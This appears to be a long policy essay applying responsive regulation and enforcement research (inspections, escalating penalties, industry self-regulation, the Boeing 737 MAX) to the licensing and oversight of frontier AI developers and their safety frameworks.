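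An irrational firm does not weigh costs and benefits, so the payoffs in the game cannot influence its behavior. Ayres and Braithwaite think such firms are rare and hard to identify in advance, but may do the most damage.

The book's remedy for irrational firms is to stop them from operating, and page 53 extends this to any firm that commits an offense "so lucrative as to be beyond deterrence". A rational developer could fit this description if it were convinced that its next model would decide the race. The theory therefore already allows a regulator to revoke some firms' licenses without first trying persuasion and fines. However, developers would have to be licensed, and the regulator would have to recognize such a developer before it released the model.

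### Harms that cannot be undone

A regulator that plays tit-for-tat always accepts the first loss. In Scholz's example, the agency loses 50 tons of pollution reduction in one year and can respond in the next, so it can risk trusting the firm because the damage from misplaced trust is small. If the first violation let a model help someone start an epidemic, or let it escape its developer's control, no later penalty would repair the harm, and the company might not be able to pay for even a small part of it. Opening with cooperation could therefore be stable, in the sense that developers usually have good reason to comply, and still be too dangerous.

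Suppose a regulator could either trust developers at first or require them to get approval before releasing a model. Trusting them adds some chance of a catastrophic violation. Approval is the better choice if that added chance, multiplied by the harm, is greater than the cost of requiring approval. If the added chance is 1 in 1,000 and approval costs $50 million, the two options are equally good when the harm is $50 billion. Neither Scholz nor the 1992 book contains this calculation or the formula for late detection.

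The result depends heavily on a probability that nobody knows. If approval would prevent only half of those violations, it removes a 1 in 2,000 chance of the harm, which must then be at least $100 billion to justify approval. If it removes only a 1 in 100,000 chance, the harm must be at least $5 trillion. People who think AI could kill everyone will consider even that figure low, while people who think such a disaster is practically impossible won't be persuaded by any estimate of the harm.

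In a 2005 paper on developing economies, Braithwaite argues that a regulator should presume in favor of starting with dialogue, even when operators put thousands of lives at risk by flouting their legal duty to run a nuclear plant safely. The regulator should override this presumption only for "compelling reasons". But Braithwaite does not think that dialogue will always be enough. A manager who lacks the engineering knowledge to run the plant must be moved from the job, and a company whose whole management system is not up to the task must lose its license.

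But a company needs that license before it can run the plant. Braithwaite is describing how to treat an operator that the state has already admitted to the industry and can remove from it. The passage supports talking first to a licensed operator that has broken a rule, but not letting anyone start a reactor and then trying to persuade them to make it safe.

Responsive regulation can therefore accommodate approval in advance. Ayres and Braithwaite count drug and motor vehicle safety regulators among their "benign big guns" because they can keep a product off the market after a company has spent heavily developing it (p. 40). They also imagine an industry pyramid that rises from self-regulation to negative licensing and then to positive licensing (p. 38). Under negative licensing, firms may operate until the state bars them; under positive licensing, they need permission first. Following the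 pyramid would still mean trying self-regulation before licensing. For a harm that could be irreversible, the calculation above is a reason to begin with licensing, as Baldwin and Black's objection about catastrophic risks also implies.

### The case for approval before release

Under an approval rule, a developer could not release a sufficiently capable model until a regulator, perhaps relying on independent auditors, had accepted evidence that the risks were tolerable. Anderljung and colleagues discussed licenses of this general kind in 2023, and some legislators have since proposed letting governments block dangerous models.

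Requiring approval before release addresses the weaknesses that the game exposes. The regulator examines the model before the public can use it, and so no longer depends entirely on discovering a violation several rounds later. Rivals under the same rule have to wait too, so a developer that takes the time to test its model properly falls less far behind. A company that suspects its model is dangerous may be willing to delay it only if its rivals must delay theirs too. Developers also hold most of the information, and the rule gives them a reason to share it with the regulator.

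Requiring approval before release may also make drastic sanctions more credible. A regulator that wants to withdraw a popular model has to face its users and the politicians who listen to them. Before release, there are no users to offend, and the model stays off the market unless the regulator approves it. A government that wants its own companies to win an international race could still press the regulator to approve a model.

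A rule about release would not prevent harm that a model might cause during training or while its developer is using it internally, and the regulator might be unable to enforce the rule against a developer in another country. Requiring approval before training would cover more of the risk, but the regulator would have to judge a model that did not yet exist.

### Cost

The most direct reply to this case is that approval costs too much. Besides the expense of tests and paperwork, each delay postpones the model's benefits, which may include reducing other risks. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* makes this point about nuclear power. A country that rejects it for fear of a catastrophe is likely to burn fossil fuels instead, which has its own dangers. The cost in the calculation above should therefore include any harm the delayed model would have prevented. If the true cost were $5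 billion instead of $50 million, an added chance of 1 in 1,000 would justify approval only for harms above $5 trillion.

This reply raises the figure that supporters of approval have to reach, but it does not show that they can't reach it. It is more persuasive for ordinary models than for the most capable ones, because most models pose little risk of catastrophe and a rule covering them all would cost a lot of money and add very little safety. This is a reason to keep the rule narrow.

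A rule that is too strict can also defeat its own purpose. On page 52, Ayres and Braithwaite discuss research suggesting that compliance falls once a standard is high enough to threaten firms' survival. A developer that expected to be refused approval might understate its model's capabilities to avoid the rule, or keep the model for its own use.

### Competence

Others doubt that regulators could make good decisions. If nobody can reliably measure how dangerous a model is, an official deciding whether to approve it may be guessing, and a refusal might do harm without preventing any.

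Nuclear regulators faced a similar problem. According to *Nuclear Power Regulation*, an article in a journal of the American Enterprise Institute, the US authorities set up their system when they had no feasible way to calculate a plant's overall safety, so they tended to regulate what they could specify, such as hardware, procedures and organization. Better techniques later provided a great deal of information, but they still could not establish with certainty how safe a whole plant was or how much each part contributed to its safety.

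Critics of approval can take this as a warning that an AI regulator might also check what is easy to check and approve a dangerous model because its paperwork was in order. Scholz quotes research by Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan on the same problem in factories, where an inspector who enforces every rule may miss a more serious danger that the rules do not mention. But the nuclear example also shows that a government can require permission for a hazardous technology before it knows how to measure the hazard, and improve its methods later.

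Supporters can add that under an approval rule, uncertainty counts against release. The regulator only has to decide whether the developer has given convincing evidence that a model is safe enough, and does not have to prove that it is dangerous. Opponents may answer that if no available evidence could be convincing, the rule amounts to a ban. Some supporters would accept a ban on a model whose failure could be catastrophic.

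A regulator with the power to refuse approval would still need developers to be candid. A company could leave out a worrying test result to get its model approved sooner. Whether this was in its interest would again depend on how much it gained, how soon the regulator found out, and whether it expected to need approval again.

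## What studies of enforcement show about escalation

The opening premise of the defense is that relying mainly on punishment works worse than cooperation backed by punishment. Researchers have looked for evidence in factories, on building sites and in tax offices, but people who cite the results often run together three claims:

- Inspections and sanctions reduce violations or harm.
- Penalties that rise when a firm keeps breaking the rules work better than uniform ones.
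- A cooperative manner achieves something that sanctions alone do not.

Supporters of deterrence also believe that inspections and sanctions work, so proof that they do would not favor responsive regulation over deterrence. The premise also requires that escalation and cooperation help. There is good evidence that inspections work and fairly good evidence for escalation, but the evidence for a cooperative manner is weak and mixed.

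### Randomly chosen inspections

The effect of workplace inspections is hard to measure because inspectors often visit in response to a recent injury. Such workplaces tend to have high injury rates that the inspectors did not cause, and injury rates usually fall after a sudden rise even without an inspection. From 1996 to 2006, however, California's workplace safety agency chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection.

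Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that the agency could have chosen but did not. Levine told Congress that an inspection reduced injuries by 9.4% on average and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The decline seemed to last at least five years. The researchers found no sign that inspections drove firms out of business or cut jobs, although their estimate for sales allowed for an effect between an 8.4% fall and an 8.8% rise.

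The same team then studied a federal program that used a lottery to choose among the most hazardous workplaces outside construction. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, covers 13,251 workplaces. The selected workplaces had 3% fewer serious injuries over four years than those not selected. If inspections did nothing, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7 times in 100, just missing the usual standard of 5 in 100. A fifth of the selected workplaces never received an inspection, and about a quarter of those not selected received one within three years, so an inspection probably prevents more injuries than the 3% suggests.

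Both studies support the view that inspections work, but they can't test escalation because the agencies chose firms at random rather than by their records. They also don't show why inspections help. Levine suggested that firms may fix a violation, learn something from the inspector or pay more attention to safety after a visit. The result is therefore compatible with both deterrence and persuasion.

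### Escalation under the Clean Air Act

In 2011, a large Texas oil refinery leaked benzene and other chemicals because a valve that should have been open was closed. Regulators classed the refinery as a "high priority violator," a status that brings closer scrutiny and larger fines. The next year, a minor release much like earlier ones drew double the usual fine. The refinery then made two investments in pollution control, and in 2013 it returned to normal scrutiny.

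Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated how much this kind of escalation achieves. Their data covered 107,705 plants in seven polluting sectors from 2007 to 2013. The averages for each quarter, from an earlier version of the study, show how sharply enforcement rises with a plant's status:

| Status of plant | Chance of inspection | Average fine | Chance of a violation |
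|---|---|---|---|
| In compliance | 8.5% | $40 | 0.3% |
| Regular violator | 23.4% | $610 | 3.2% |
| High priority violator | 39.6% | $8,050 | 9.3% |

These averages do not show whether escalation works, because the worst plants attract the most scrutiny and commit the most violations. Blundell and colleagues therefore built a model in which a plant invests in pollution control when that costs it less than continued enforcement would. They inferred the cost of each kind of enforcement from the plants' actual decisions. High priority status cost the average plant as much as an extra fine of $10,900 a quarter, and a new investment cost it as much as a $480,000 fine.

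In a simulation where the regulator fines all violators alike, the damage from pollution would rise by 164% if total fines stayed the same. To prevent that rise, the regulator would have to collect 519% more in fines. In the earlier version, fines in proportion to the damage each plant did would also have to total 413% more to keep pollution at its actual level.

Escalation can work better because cleanup costs differ between plants and the regulator can't adjust its fines to those costs. Plants that can clean up cheaply may invest while fines are still low, which leaves heavy fines for the rest. Only 4.2% of plants were ever high priority violators during the period. Escalation is useful to an agency that can't fine as much as it likes, and bankruptcy law, legal caps and political pressure limit the fines the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can impose. Making fines rise more steeply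 than they already did would have achieved little.

This study provides the most direct evidence that escalation works better than uniform penalties, but it depends on a simulation. The agency never abolished escalation, and real plants might not have reacted as the model predicts. The model assumes that plants respond only to cost, not to duty or resentment. The data also don't capture small improvements in how a plant operates. And because the study did not measure how officials treated plant managers, it supports escalating penalties but doesn't show that regulators should start with persuasion.

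### What a cooperative manner adds

Scholz, whose pollution game supplied the theory, later studied whether cooperation improves workplace safety enforcement. *Cooperative Regulatory Enforcement and the Politics of Administrative Effectiveness* (Scholz 1991) analyzed state-level enforcement by OSHA and found evidence that enforcement reduced injuries more when it was cooperative. This supports the claim that a cooperative manner helps. But cooperation was not randomly assigned, and states with cooperative inspectors may differ from others in ways that also affect injuries.

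Scholz also found that the people the policy was supposed to benefit opposed cooperation and sabotaged it. In workplace safety, these are workers and the groups that represent them. Scholz attributed their opposition partly to how hard it is to control officials who cooperate. For example, a union can count the fines an inspector imposes, but if there are none, it may not know whether the inspector got the company to make repairs or gave in to it. Ayres and Braithwaite want such groups to help oversee enforcement, so their plan could bring in people who would rather end the cooperation it is meant to protect.

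Morantz, in *Construction Site Regulation and OSHA Decentralization*, reports a less favorable result from the construction industry. State inspectors seemed to enforce the rules less strictly than federal ones, and repeat inspections of a site or firm significantly reduced later violations only under federal enforcement. This does not contradict Scholz, because lax inspectors are not necessarily cooperative, but it does suggest that inspections can fail to reduce later violations when enforcement is mild.

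The closest test of the theory as a whole comes from Australia. In 2004 and 2005, Christine Parker and Vibeke Lehmann Nielsen surveyed 2,321 of the country's largest businesses about the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), and 999 (43%) replied. *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement*, one of their analyses of how firms experienced investigations, distinguishes tit-for-tat from a "restorative justice" style, which relies more on dialogue and repairing harm. They found little evidence that the agency practiced tit-for-tat. Where it did, they found some evidence, though not much, that firms behaved better, but firms' attitudes did not improve. The restorative style had clearer effects on attitudes but none on behavior.

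Tit-for-tat may be rare because it requires a regulator and a firm to deal with each other repeatedly. Braithwaite and Hong (2014), in *The iteration deficit in responsive regulation*, observe that this seldom happens and propose appointing something like ambassadors to firms. If this explains the Australian result, the survey is better evidence of how seldom agencies can use the strategy than of how well it works.

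Parker and Nielsen (2011), in *The Fels Effect*, used the same survey to study the agency's reputation under Allan Fels, a chairman known for publicizing its cases aggressively. Of the 898 firms they could classify, 46% saw the agency as threatening, 35% as unthreatening, and 19% as both strong and fair. Fear of the agency had some influence on how firms managed compliance, but seeing it as both strong and fair had a more positive influence and also improved their attitudes.

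Parker and Nielsen take this as support for responsive regulation, but think a firm's resources and management style probably matter more than its opinion of the regulator. One senior person answered for each firm and described its compliance systems, not its actual violations. Firms that already take the law seriously may also be more likely to see a regulator as fair. The survey therefore gives only modest support to the claim that a cooperative manner improves compliance.

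### The tax office's pyramid

The Australian Taxation Office deliberately adopted the enforcement pyramid. In the late 1990s, many Australians thought it acceptable not to pay tax on cash income, and the office needed public cooperation for a new goods and services tax. Valerie Braithwaite (2007), in *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, describes the resulting Compliance Model, which begins with education and dialogue and rises through audits to prosecution and prison. Officers consider how serious the offense is and how far the taxpayer admits fault and tries to make amends. Tax authorities in Britain, New Zealand, Indonesia, Timor-Leste and Pennsylvania have adapted the model.

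Its popularity shows that officials found it usable, but not that people paid more tax. Valerie Braithwaite also describes Vivienne Waller's findings on officers' visits to used-car dealers, which were supposed to check business registrations and build a good relationship. The dealers did not believe this, because the government already had the information. The officers were unsure whether to look for signs of evasion. Some visits led to enforcement, and Waller doubted that any good could come from telling dealers one thing and doing another. A visit that officials describe as cooperative can do more damage than an open audit if the firm suspects a trick.

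In *Relational republican regulation*, John Braithwaite argues that regulation can be built on relationships even in tax, where 99% of routine action involves no face-to-face contact. An agency that wants to do this has to decide which encounters are worth an officer's time.

Regulatory Frontlines' *Responsive regulation (3)* warns that writers may have forced some reported successes to fit the theory. It also describes how local regulators in Jiangsu, a Chinese province, reversed the usual order. They enforced new energy efficiency rules coercively at first, then relaxed once they knew which firms were willing to comply. Jungmin Zhu and Marian Chertow, who studied the case, observed that this approach made clear to firms that the rules were now in force. The case comes from one province under an authoritarian government, but it suggests that regulators can respond to a firm's conduct without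 trying persuasion first.

### British safety enforcement

Steve Tombs and David Whyte think the language of cooperation can help governments abandon enforcement. *A deadly consensus* (2010) examines the Health and Safety Executive, which polices British workplaces. In 2000, the government adopted a strategy that emphasized partnership with employers. Five years later, an official review proposed cutting inspections by up to a third across all regulators and giving more advice, on the view that most businesses obey the law.

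The Executive's staff fell by 12% between 2002 and 2008. In its largest division, inspections fell by 26% in two years, and investigations of major injuries fell by 43% between 2001–02 and 2006–07. Tombs and Whyte conclude that regulators who adopt Braithwaite's advice to walk softly and carry a big stick tend to keep the persuasion but lose the threat of punishment. They argue that a system that depends on employers to regulate themselves is vulnerable when both inspectors and trade unions lose the power to put pressure on employers. In *Transcending the deregulation debate* (2013), they add that responsive regulation can let deregulation gather momentum when officials combine it with risk-based targeting.

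These figures measure what the agency did, not how many more workers were hurt as a result. Tombs and Whyte also say they are not claiming an exact causal link between particular political decisions and changes in enforcement. A government that wanted to save money and please business might have made the same cuts even if nobody had written about responsive regulation.

Defenders can reply that Britain was removing the top of the pyramid, which Ayres and Braithwaite had warned against. This answers the charge that the theory recommends what Britain did, but it is less help to someone who uses the theory to justify collaboration in practice, because a politician can repeat the theory's favorable language about business and leave out the penalties.

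Cuts in enforcement do not always last, but people may be hurt before the cuts are reversed. According to page 8 of the 1992 book, the EPA's enforcement actions under the Clean Water Act had fallen to 27% of their 1977 peak by 1982. After a public backlash, they were 30% above that peak in 1984. OSHA assessed no penalties above $100,000 in Ronald Reagan's first presidential term and 57 in his second.

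### Laws that firms do not respect

Another criticism concerns escalation itself. *Consequences of Tit‐for‐Tat Enforcement* (2019) proposes that the strategy is likely to succeed only if the law roughly matches the morality of those who must obey it. They need to support what the law requires, accept the authority of whoever made it, and agree with how it assigns blame. If an inspector fines a firm for an accident that its managers believe they took every reasonable care to prevent, a heavier fine the next time may look to them like persecution, and they may resist more.

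The article derives this hypothesis from earlier theories and close observation of how firms comply, and does not test it experimentally. As a remedy, it proposes that agencies build support for the law among those they regulate, which requires more skilled inspectors. Some of Fels's critics made a similar complaint about the ACCC. One lawyer told Parker that the ACCC's habit of suing companies over minor breaches had discouraged compliance.

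Parker (2021), in *From Responsive Regulation to Ecological Compliance*, repeats Braithwaite's answer that coercion seems more legitimate when dialogue has come first. This is a good answer for managers who accept the rule but expect fair treatment. It is less convincing for those who reject the rule itself, since dialogue won't make a law seem just to someone who thinks it should not exist.

Defenders can also point out that a firm that dislikes a law may still comply because resistance is expensive. Blundell and colleagues' model does not include moral opinions, and escalation still gets plants to invest. But resentment could matter more where a regulator depends on information that firms volunteer.

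A regulator should be cautious about believing a firm that says a law lacks legitimacy. Parker and Nielsen warn that big businesses can complain of unfair treatment to weaken an effective regulator, and Fels said this from experience. If frontier developers said that tougher enforcement would make them unwilling to cooperate, officials would have to judge whether this was a true prediction or a bargaining tactic.

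### Applying the evidence to frontier developers

The studies of inspections and pollution cover many ordinary businesses. The firms in the California study had 34 employees on average. A handful of frontier developers would be too few for a comparable experiment, because one unusual company could determine the result. A regulator would have to learn mostly from individual cases, which are easier to misread.

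The penalties do not transfer well either. For a company with revenue of $1 billion a quarter, the $10,900 burden of high priority status would be about a thousandth of one percent. Blundell and colleagues show that escalation works when the upper levels cost a plant enough to make investment worthwhile, but they do not examine fines that a firm would hardly notice. Parker acknowledges that regulators may be unable to fine a large, profitable firm enough to deter it from fixing prices, and suggests publicity, which can lead customers, investors and rating agencies to impose costs of their own. The EPA's experience gives this some support. Reporters obtained its list of high priority violators that were slow to fix their problems, and publishing the list seems to have made violations more expensive by attracting attention from local politicians and environmental groups. Publicity might be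 less of a deterrent to a developer whose customers have few alternatives.

The harms from frontier AI are also harder to measure. Levine and colleagues could use insurance claims to measure injuries, and Blundell and colleagues could put a dollar value on pollution in each county. The worst harms people fear from AI may happen once or never, so years without a catastrophe would not prove that a regulator had the right approach. The regulator would have to decide when to escalate from indirect signs, such as failed tests, late reports and minor incidents, without knowing how closely they reflect the danger.

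Firms' own reports would be an unreliable guide. In the late 1980s, OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for keeping poor injury records. The injury rates that very large manufacturing plants reported then more than doubled, because they were recording injuries they had previously left out. If an AI regulator got developers to report incidents honestly, reported incidents might rise at first, and the developers that reported most fully could appear to deserve the most punishment.

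## Forms of co-regulation and how they have performed

No regulator has enough staff to watch everything a firm does. According to a figure quoted in Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992, p. 103), the US government monitored only 1 or 2% of safety-related activities at nuclear plants each year. Governments therefore leave part of the work to firms. Co-regulation is a general name for arrangements in which firms and the state share the writing, monitoring or enforcement of rules. *Responsive Regulation* uses the word more narrowly, for rules that an industry association writes and a government oversees.

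### Who does what

Under voluntary self-regulation, companies or their trade association write a code and police it themselves. Enforced self-regulation is the second level of the industry pyramid. Each firm still writes its own rules, but the state approves them and punishes violations.

Management-based regulation requires a firm to study its hazards and write a plan for controlling them, but lets the firm decide much of what goes in the plan. US rules on oil spills worked this way when Ayres and Braithwaite described them (p. 117). A company had to prepare a plan and have an engineer certify it. The EPA reviewed the plan only if oil spilled, but could seek penalties of $5,000 a day from a company that did not follow it.

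Under principles-based regulation, the state sets a broad requirement, for example that AI systems be safe and secure, and firms work out what this means in practice. Under delegated certification, the state writes the rules, but private inspectors, sometimes the firm's own employees, decide whether a product meets them.

| Form | Who writes the rules | Who approves them | Who checks compliance | Who punishes breaches |
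|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary self-regulation | Firms or their association | Firms or their association | Usually each firm | The association, if anyone |
| Enforced self-regulation | Each firm, above a legal minimum | The state | The firm's compliance staff, whom the state audits | The firm, then the state |
| Management-based regulation | Each firm, because the state requires a plan | Often nobody in government | The firm, with some state inspection | The state |
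| Principles-based regulation | The state writes principles and firms fill in the details | The state judges whether the details are adequate | The state or outside auditors | The state |
| Delegated certification | The state | The state | Private certifiers or the firm's employees | The state |

Real systems often mix these forms. The spill plans, for example, were management-based but relied on a private engineer for certification.

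### Enforced self-regulation

Under the enforced self-regulation that Ayres and Braithwaite describe, a company would propose its own rules, public interest groups could comment on them, and the agency would return any that were too weak. The company would then set up its own inspection group, and government inspectors would mainly check that this group was independent and tough enough. If managers overruled the group, its director would have to tell the agency, and failing to do so would be a crime. Ayres and Braithwaite do not claim that enforced self-regulation is desirable in most circumstances (p. 101).

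No industry had the whole system in 1992, but some had parts of it. US mining companies wrote plans for supporting their mine roofs, and the government approved and enforced those plans. After a roof fall killed one miner and injured another, a court sentenced an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company to 60 days in prison for not following the approved plan. A court also upheld penalties against Chrysler for departing from the specifications in its emissions certificate, even though Chrysler argued that its vehicles still met federal limits.

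Pages 110 to 116 list eleven strengths. Five concern the rules, which would fit each company better, change faster, leave room for better safeguards, cover more hazards and spare companies from following two rulebooks. Managers would feel more committed to rules they had written, and business would bear more of the cost of its own regulation. The other four concern enforcement. Company inspectors would catch more offenders, and companies would discipline more of those they caught. Prosecutors could more easily prove a breach of a simple, specific rule. Managers would usually give in to their compliance staff, because the alternative would be a dispute in front of the regulator.

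The claim about company inspectors draws on Braithwaite's research in the drug industry. The American parent company of one Australian plant sent three inspectors there twice a year, unannounced, for more than a week each time. The government sent one inspector for one day a year. At another company, a quality manager slipped weak samples into a production run to see whether laboratory staff would report them. A government inspector had no legal power to do this.

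Pages 120 to 128 list the ten weaknesses. Agencies would bear the cost of approving so many sets of rules, and companies would face delay and paperwork. Government inspectors can be more efficient than a company's own where firms are small, or where an inspector can carry good ideas from one firm to another. Business might gain more influence over the regulator, since national campaigners are less likely to notice a negotiation about one factory. Courts might object to enforcing private rules, different rules for different firms might weaken the moral force of the law, and corporations might gain too much power over their employees. Companies may also be worse than governments at getting people to obey. A company could write loopholes into its rules, and its inspection group could never be fully independent.

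Ayres and Braithwaite reply to most of these. They accept that negotiation is wrong for some rules, such as a limit on coal dust, which they think should apply to every mine in the country. On loopholes, they admit they have no satisfactory answer except that companies find ways around every system. Readers of early drafts worried most about the inspection group's independence. Braithwaite answered that he had seen such groups win many arguments with executives in the drug, coal and nursing home industries. However, companies that let a researcher interview their staff may be better than average.

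### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried a much weaker arrangement. In the 1980s, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In industry polls, most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes on their members only in industries that citizens and governments consider untrustworthy, unsafe or lacking in self-control.

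In 1989, the chemical industry's main US association created a program called Responsible Care and required all its members to join. The program's codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets. A company had to reduce its waste continually, for example, but could choose by how much. Companies assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had expelled none by 2000.

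King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical firms. They used reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity and adjusting for each plant's size and type of product. Members tended to pollute more than other firms in the same line of business, and once in the program they improved more slowly than nonmembers. The difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant after King and Lenox adjusted for lasting differences between firms, but they still found no evidence that the program had helped. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the same period, so a member could cite the industry's progress even if it had contributed little.

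Such comparisons are difficult because firms choose whether to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to separate the effect of membership from differences between firms that join and firms that don't, partly by using data on each company's other plants. Across 3,278 plants, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%, while pollution from all plants was falling by about 4% a year. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, reported increases of 7 to 9%, measured relative to plant size, and only in some versions of the analysis. The evidence that the program failed to reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made pollution worse.

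The program seems to have done much better on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. A different statistical method gave a smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which would still have saved $180 million a year.

A likely reason for the contrast is that a serious accident damages the company's own plant and gets into the news, while routine pollution mostly harms other people. Ayres and Braithwaite predicted (p. 106) that voluntary programs would stop violations that cost a company money, but that companies would commonly ignore recommendations that were expensive to follow. If the same is true of AI, voluntary commitments should do more to prevent theft of a developer's models than to prevent harm to strangers.

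These studies cover Responsible Care only up to 2001. In *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002), a defender of the program said the industry had since replaced its codes and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification. The studies are evidence against self-regulation without outside checks, but the later version of Responsible Care needs its own evaluation.

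### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. The companies that ran US nuclear plants responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which they inspect one another's plants. In a 1994 book, Joseph Rees judged the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

King and Lenox draw on Rees to explain why this program might have worked better than Responsible Care. The program involved fewer companies, and government regulation reduced the economic competition between them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet," could also punish an operator that ignored its peers. By 2000, the institute had twice shown the commission its assessment of an operator. The commission then carried out its own inspection, and in one case ordered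 a shutdown.

Two referrals in about 20 years could mean that operators nearly always fixed their problems because they feared the commission, or that the institute was reluctant to report its own members. The institute's effect is hard to measure because, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note, almost all the firms in a concentrated industry tend to join such a program at the same time, which leaves no comparison group.

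Like the nuclear power industry, frontier AI has few companies, and any of them could damage the reputation of the others. But AI developers compete fiercely, and a company that shared its safety methods or admitted a weakness might help a rival. They also have no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut down a plant.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether a new airliner may carry passengers, but it has long authorized manufacturers' employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing's employees did this for the 737 MAX.

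The Boeing 737 MAX had new software that pushed its nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, and the FAA then grounded the plane for 20 months. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, and it agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, including a $243.6 million criminal penalty.

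The FAA could sanction Boeing, and Boeing could expect to keep needing its approval for many years. Scholz's game predicts cooperation under these conditions, provided that the agency detects cheating soon enough. The FAA properly understood the software only after people had died. An agency that relies on a company's staff for technical knowledge may not know when to use its powers.

Delegation was only part of the problem. The two pilots misled FAA officials directly, and could have done so even if the agency had inspected the whole design itself. The FAA had also delegated certification for decades while flying became very safe. Still, if more of the agency's own engineers had examined the design, it would have been more likely to question software that depended on a single sensor.

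### When firms keep their commitments

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied US plants under the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003 to find out when companies that promise to regulate themselves follow through. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and when they had made the promise without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a history of violations were significantly less likely to follow through.

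The finding about threats is compatible with the enforcement pyramid, because the book advises keeping threats in the background. A company has a reason to keep a promise if it expects inspectors to notice its conduct, but one that makes a promise only to escape a particular penalty may do just enough to avoid it. AI developers have made some voluntary commitments while legislators were considering binding rules, so their promises could be of either kind.

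Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2008) found a similar division between good and bad firms. It examined an EPA program that reduces penalties for companies that look for their own violations and report them. On average, plants that joined had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution. The evidence was strong for plants with clean records, which inspectors then visited less often, but there was no such evidence for plants with poor records. Self-regulation seems to help good companies improve but do little to reform the firms that worry regulators most.

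Taken with the three industries, these studies suggest that co-regulation works better when outsiders inspect the companies and someone can act on what the inspectors find. A shared reputation gives companies a reason to start a program, but it doesn't explain why some programs work better than others, since the chemical and nuclear industries both had one. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect its members' reputation by changing how the public sees them instead of what they do. Outside inspection makes this harder. Responsible Care had none, and at Boeing inspection depended too much on the company. In the nuclear industry, the commission acted on what inspectors found.

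The power to expel a member probably matters less than it sounds. Companies can benefit from much of a trade association's lobbying without belonging to it, so expulsion may do them little harm unless customers, insurers or the state treat it as a warning. Antitrust law can also limit how competitors punish one another. If the leading AI developers agreed to shun a reckless rival, they might have to show that they were not just trying to get rid of a competitor.

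### What kind of regulation is a safety framework?

A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. A framework that the developer writes, interprets and can change at will is voluntary self-regulation. A law that required every developer to have a framework, but did not specify its contents, would be management-based regulation. A framework becomes enforced self-regulation only if the state approves it and can punish breaches.

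The state needs the power both to approve a framework's contents and to punish breaches of it. If it could only punish breaches, a developer would be safest promising very little. If it could only approve the framework, the developer could ignore the document after approval. The state would also have to approve changes, or a company could remove an inconvenient limit just before its next model crossed it. The Chrysler case shows how a regulator might penalize a developer for skipping a promised test, even if the model turned out to be harmless.

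These penalties would also give a regulator an option between a warning and a ban. In *The regulatory state and beyond*, Scott calls a pyramid "broken" if it has a large gap between warnings and the next sanction.

The work of approving rules is the weakness in the 1992 book that matters least for frontier AI, because there are so few developers. Mine safety officials approved most plans in a couple of working days and spent up to 30 on an innovative one. Even if an AI framework took a hundred times as long as a routine mine plan, a small office could handle the reviews. Finding officials who can recognize a bad framework would be harder. Keeping the compliance group independent would also be difficult, since a head of safety who owned shares in the company could lose a lot of money by reporting it.

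### From principles to rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that governments begin by requiring developers to follow high-level principles and some specific rules. Regulators and third parties would closely oversee how developers applied the principles, while the state urgently hired and trained more experts. Over time, more requirements would become detailed rules, such as a fixed procedure for testing a model for dangerous capabilities.

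Schuett and colleagues argue that nobody yet knows enough to write good rules. The risks are changing quickly, many safety practices are new, and developers are in the best position to improve them. A detailed rule could soon be out of date, or encourage companies to meet its wording without improving safety. But Schuett and colleagues also assume that companies' incentives differ from the public interest, so they do not trust developers to choose well by themselves and want close oversight from the beginning.

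Schuett and colleagues also assume that regulators have limited expertise but are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. Critics can object that both tasks require much of the same knowledge. An official who does not know which tests a developer should run may not notice that an important one is missing. Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-based approach might be better if their assumptions are wrong.

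Another objection is that principles are hard to enforce. Ayres and Braithwaite give the example, on page 109, of laws that require company accounts to be "true and fair." A company accused of breaking such a law can easily find an eminent accountant to defend its methods. A developer whose model had caused harm could likewise find an expert to testify that its precautions were reasonable. Ayres and Braithwaite's solution is for each company to write specific rules that meet the general standard, and for the state to approve and enforce them. Governments could approve and enforce developers' safety frameworks in the same way while learning enough to write common rules for the whole industry.

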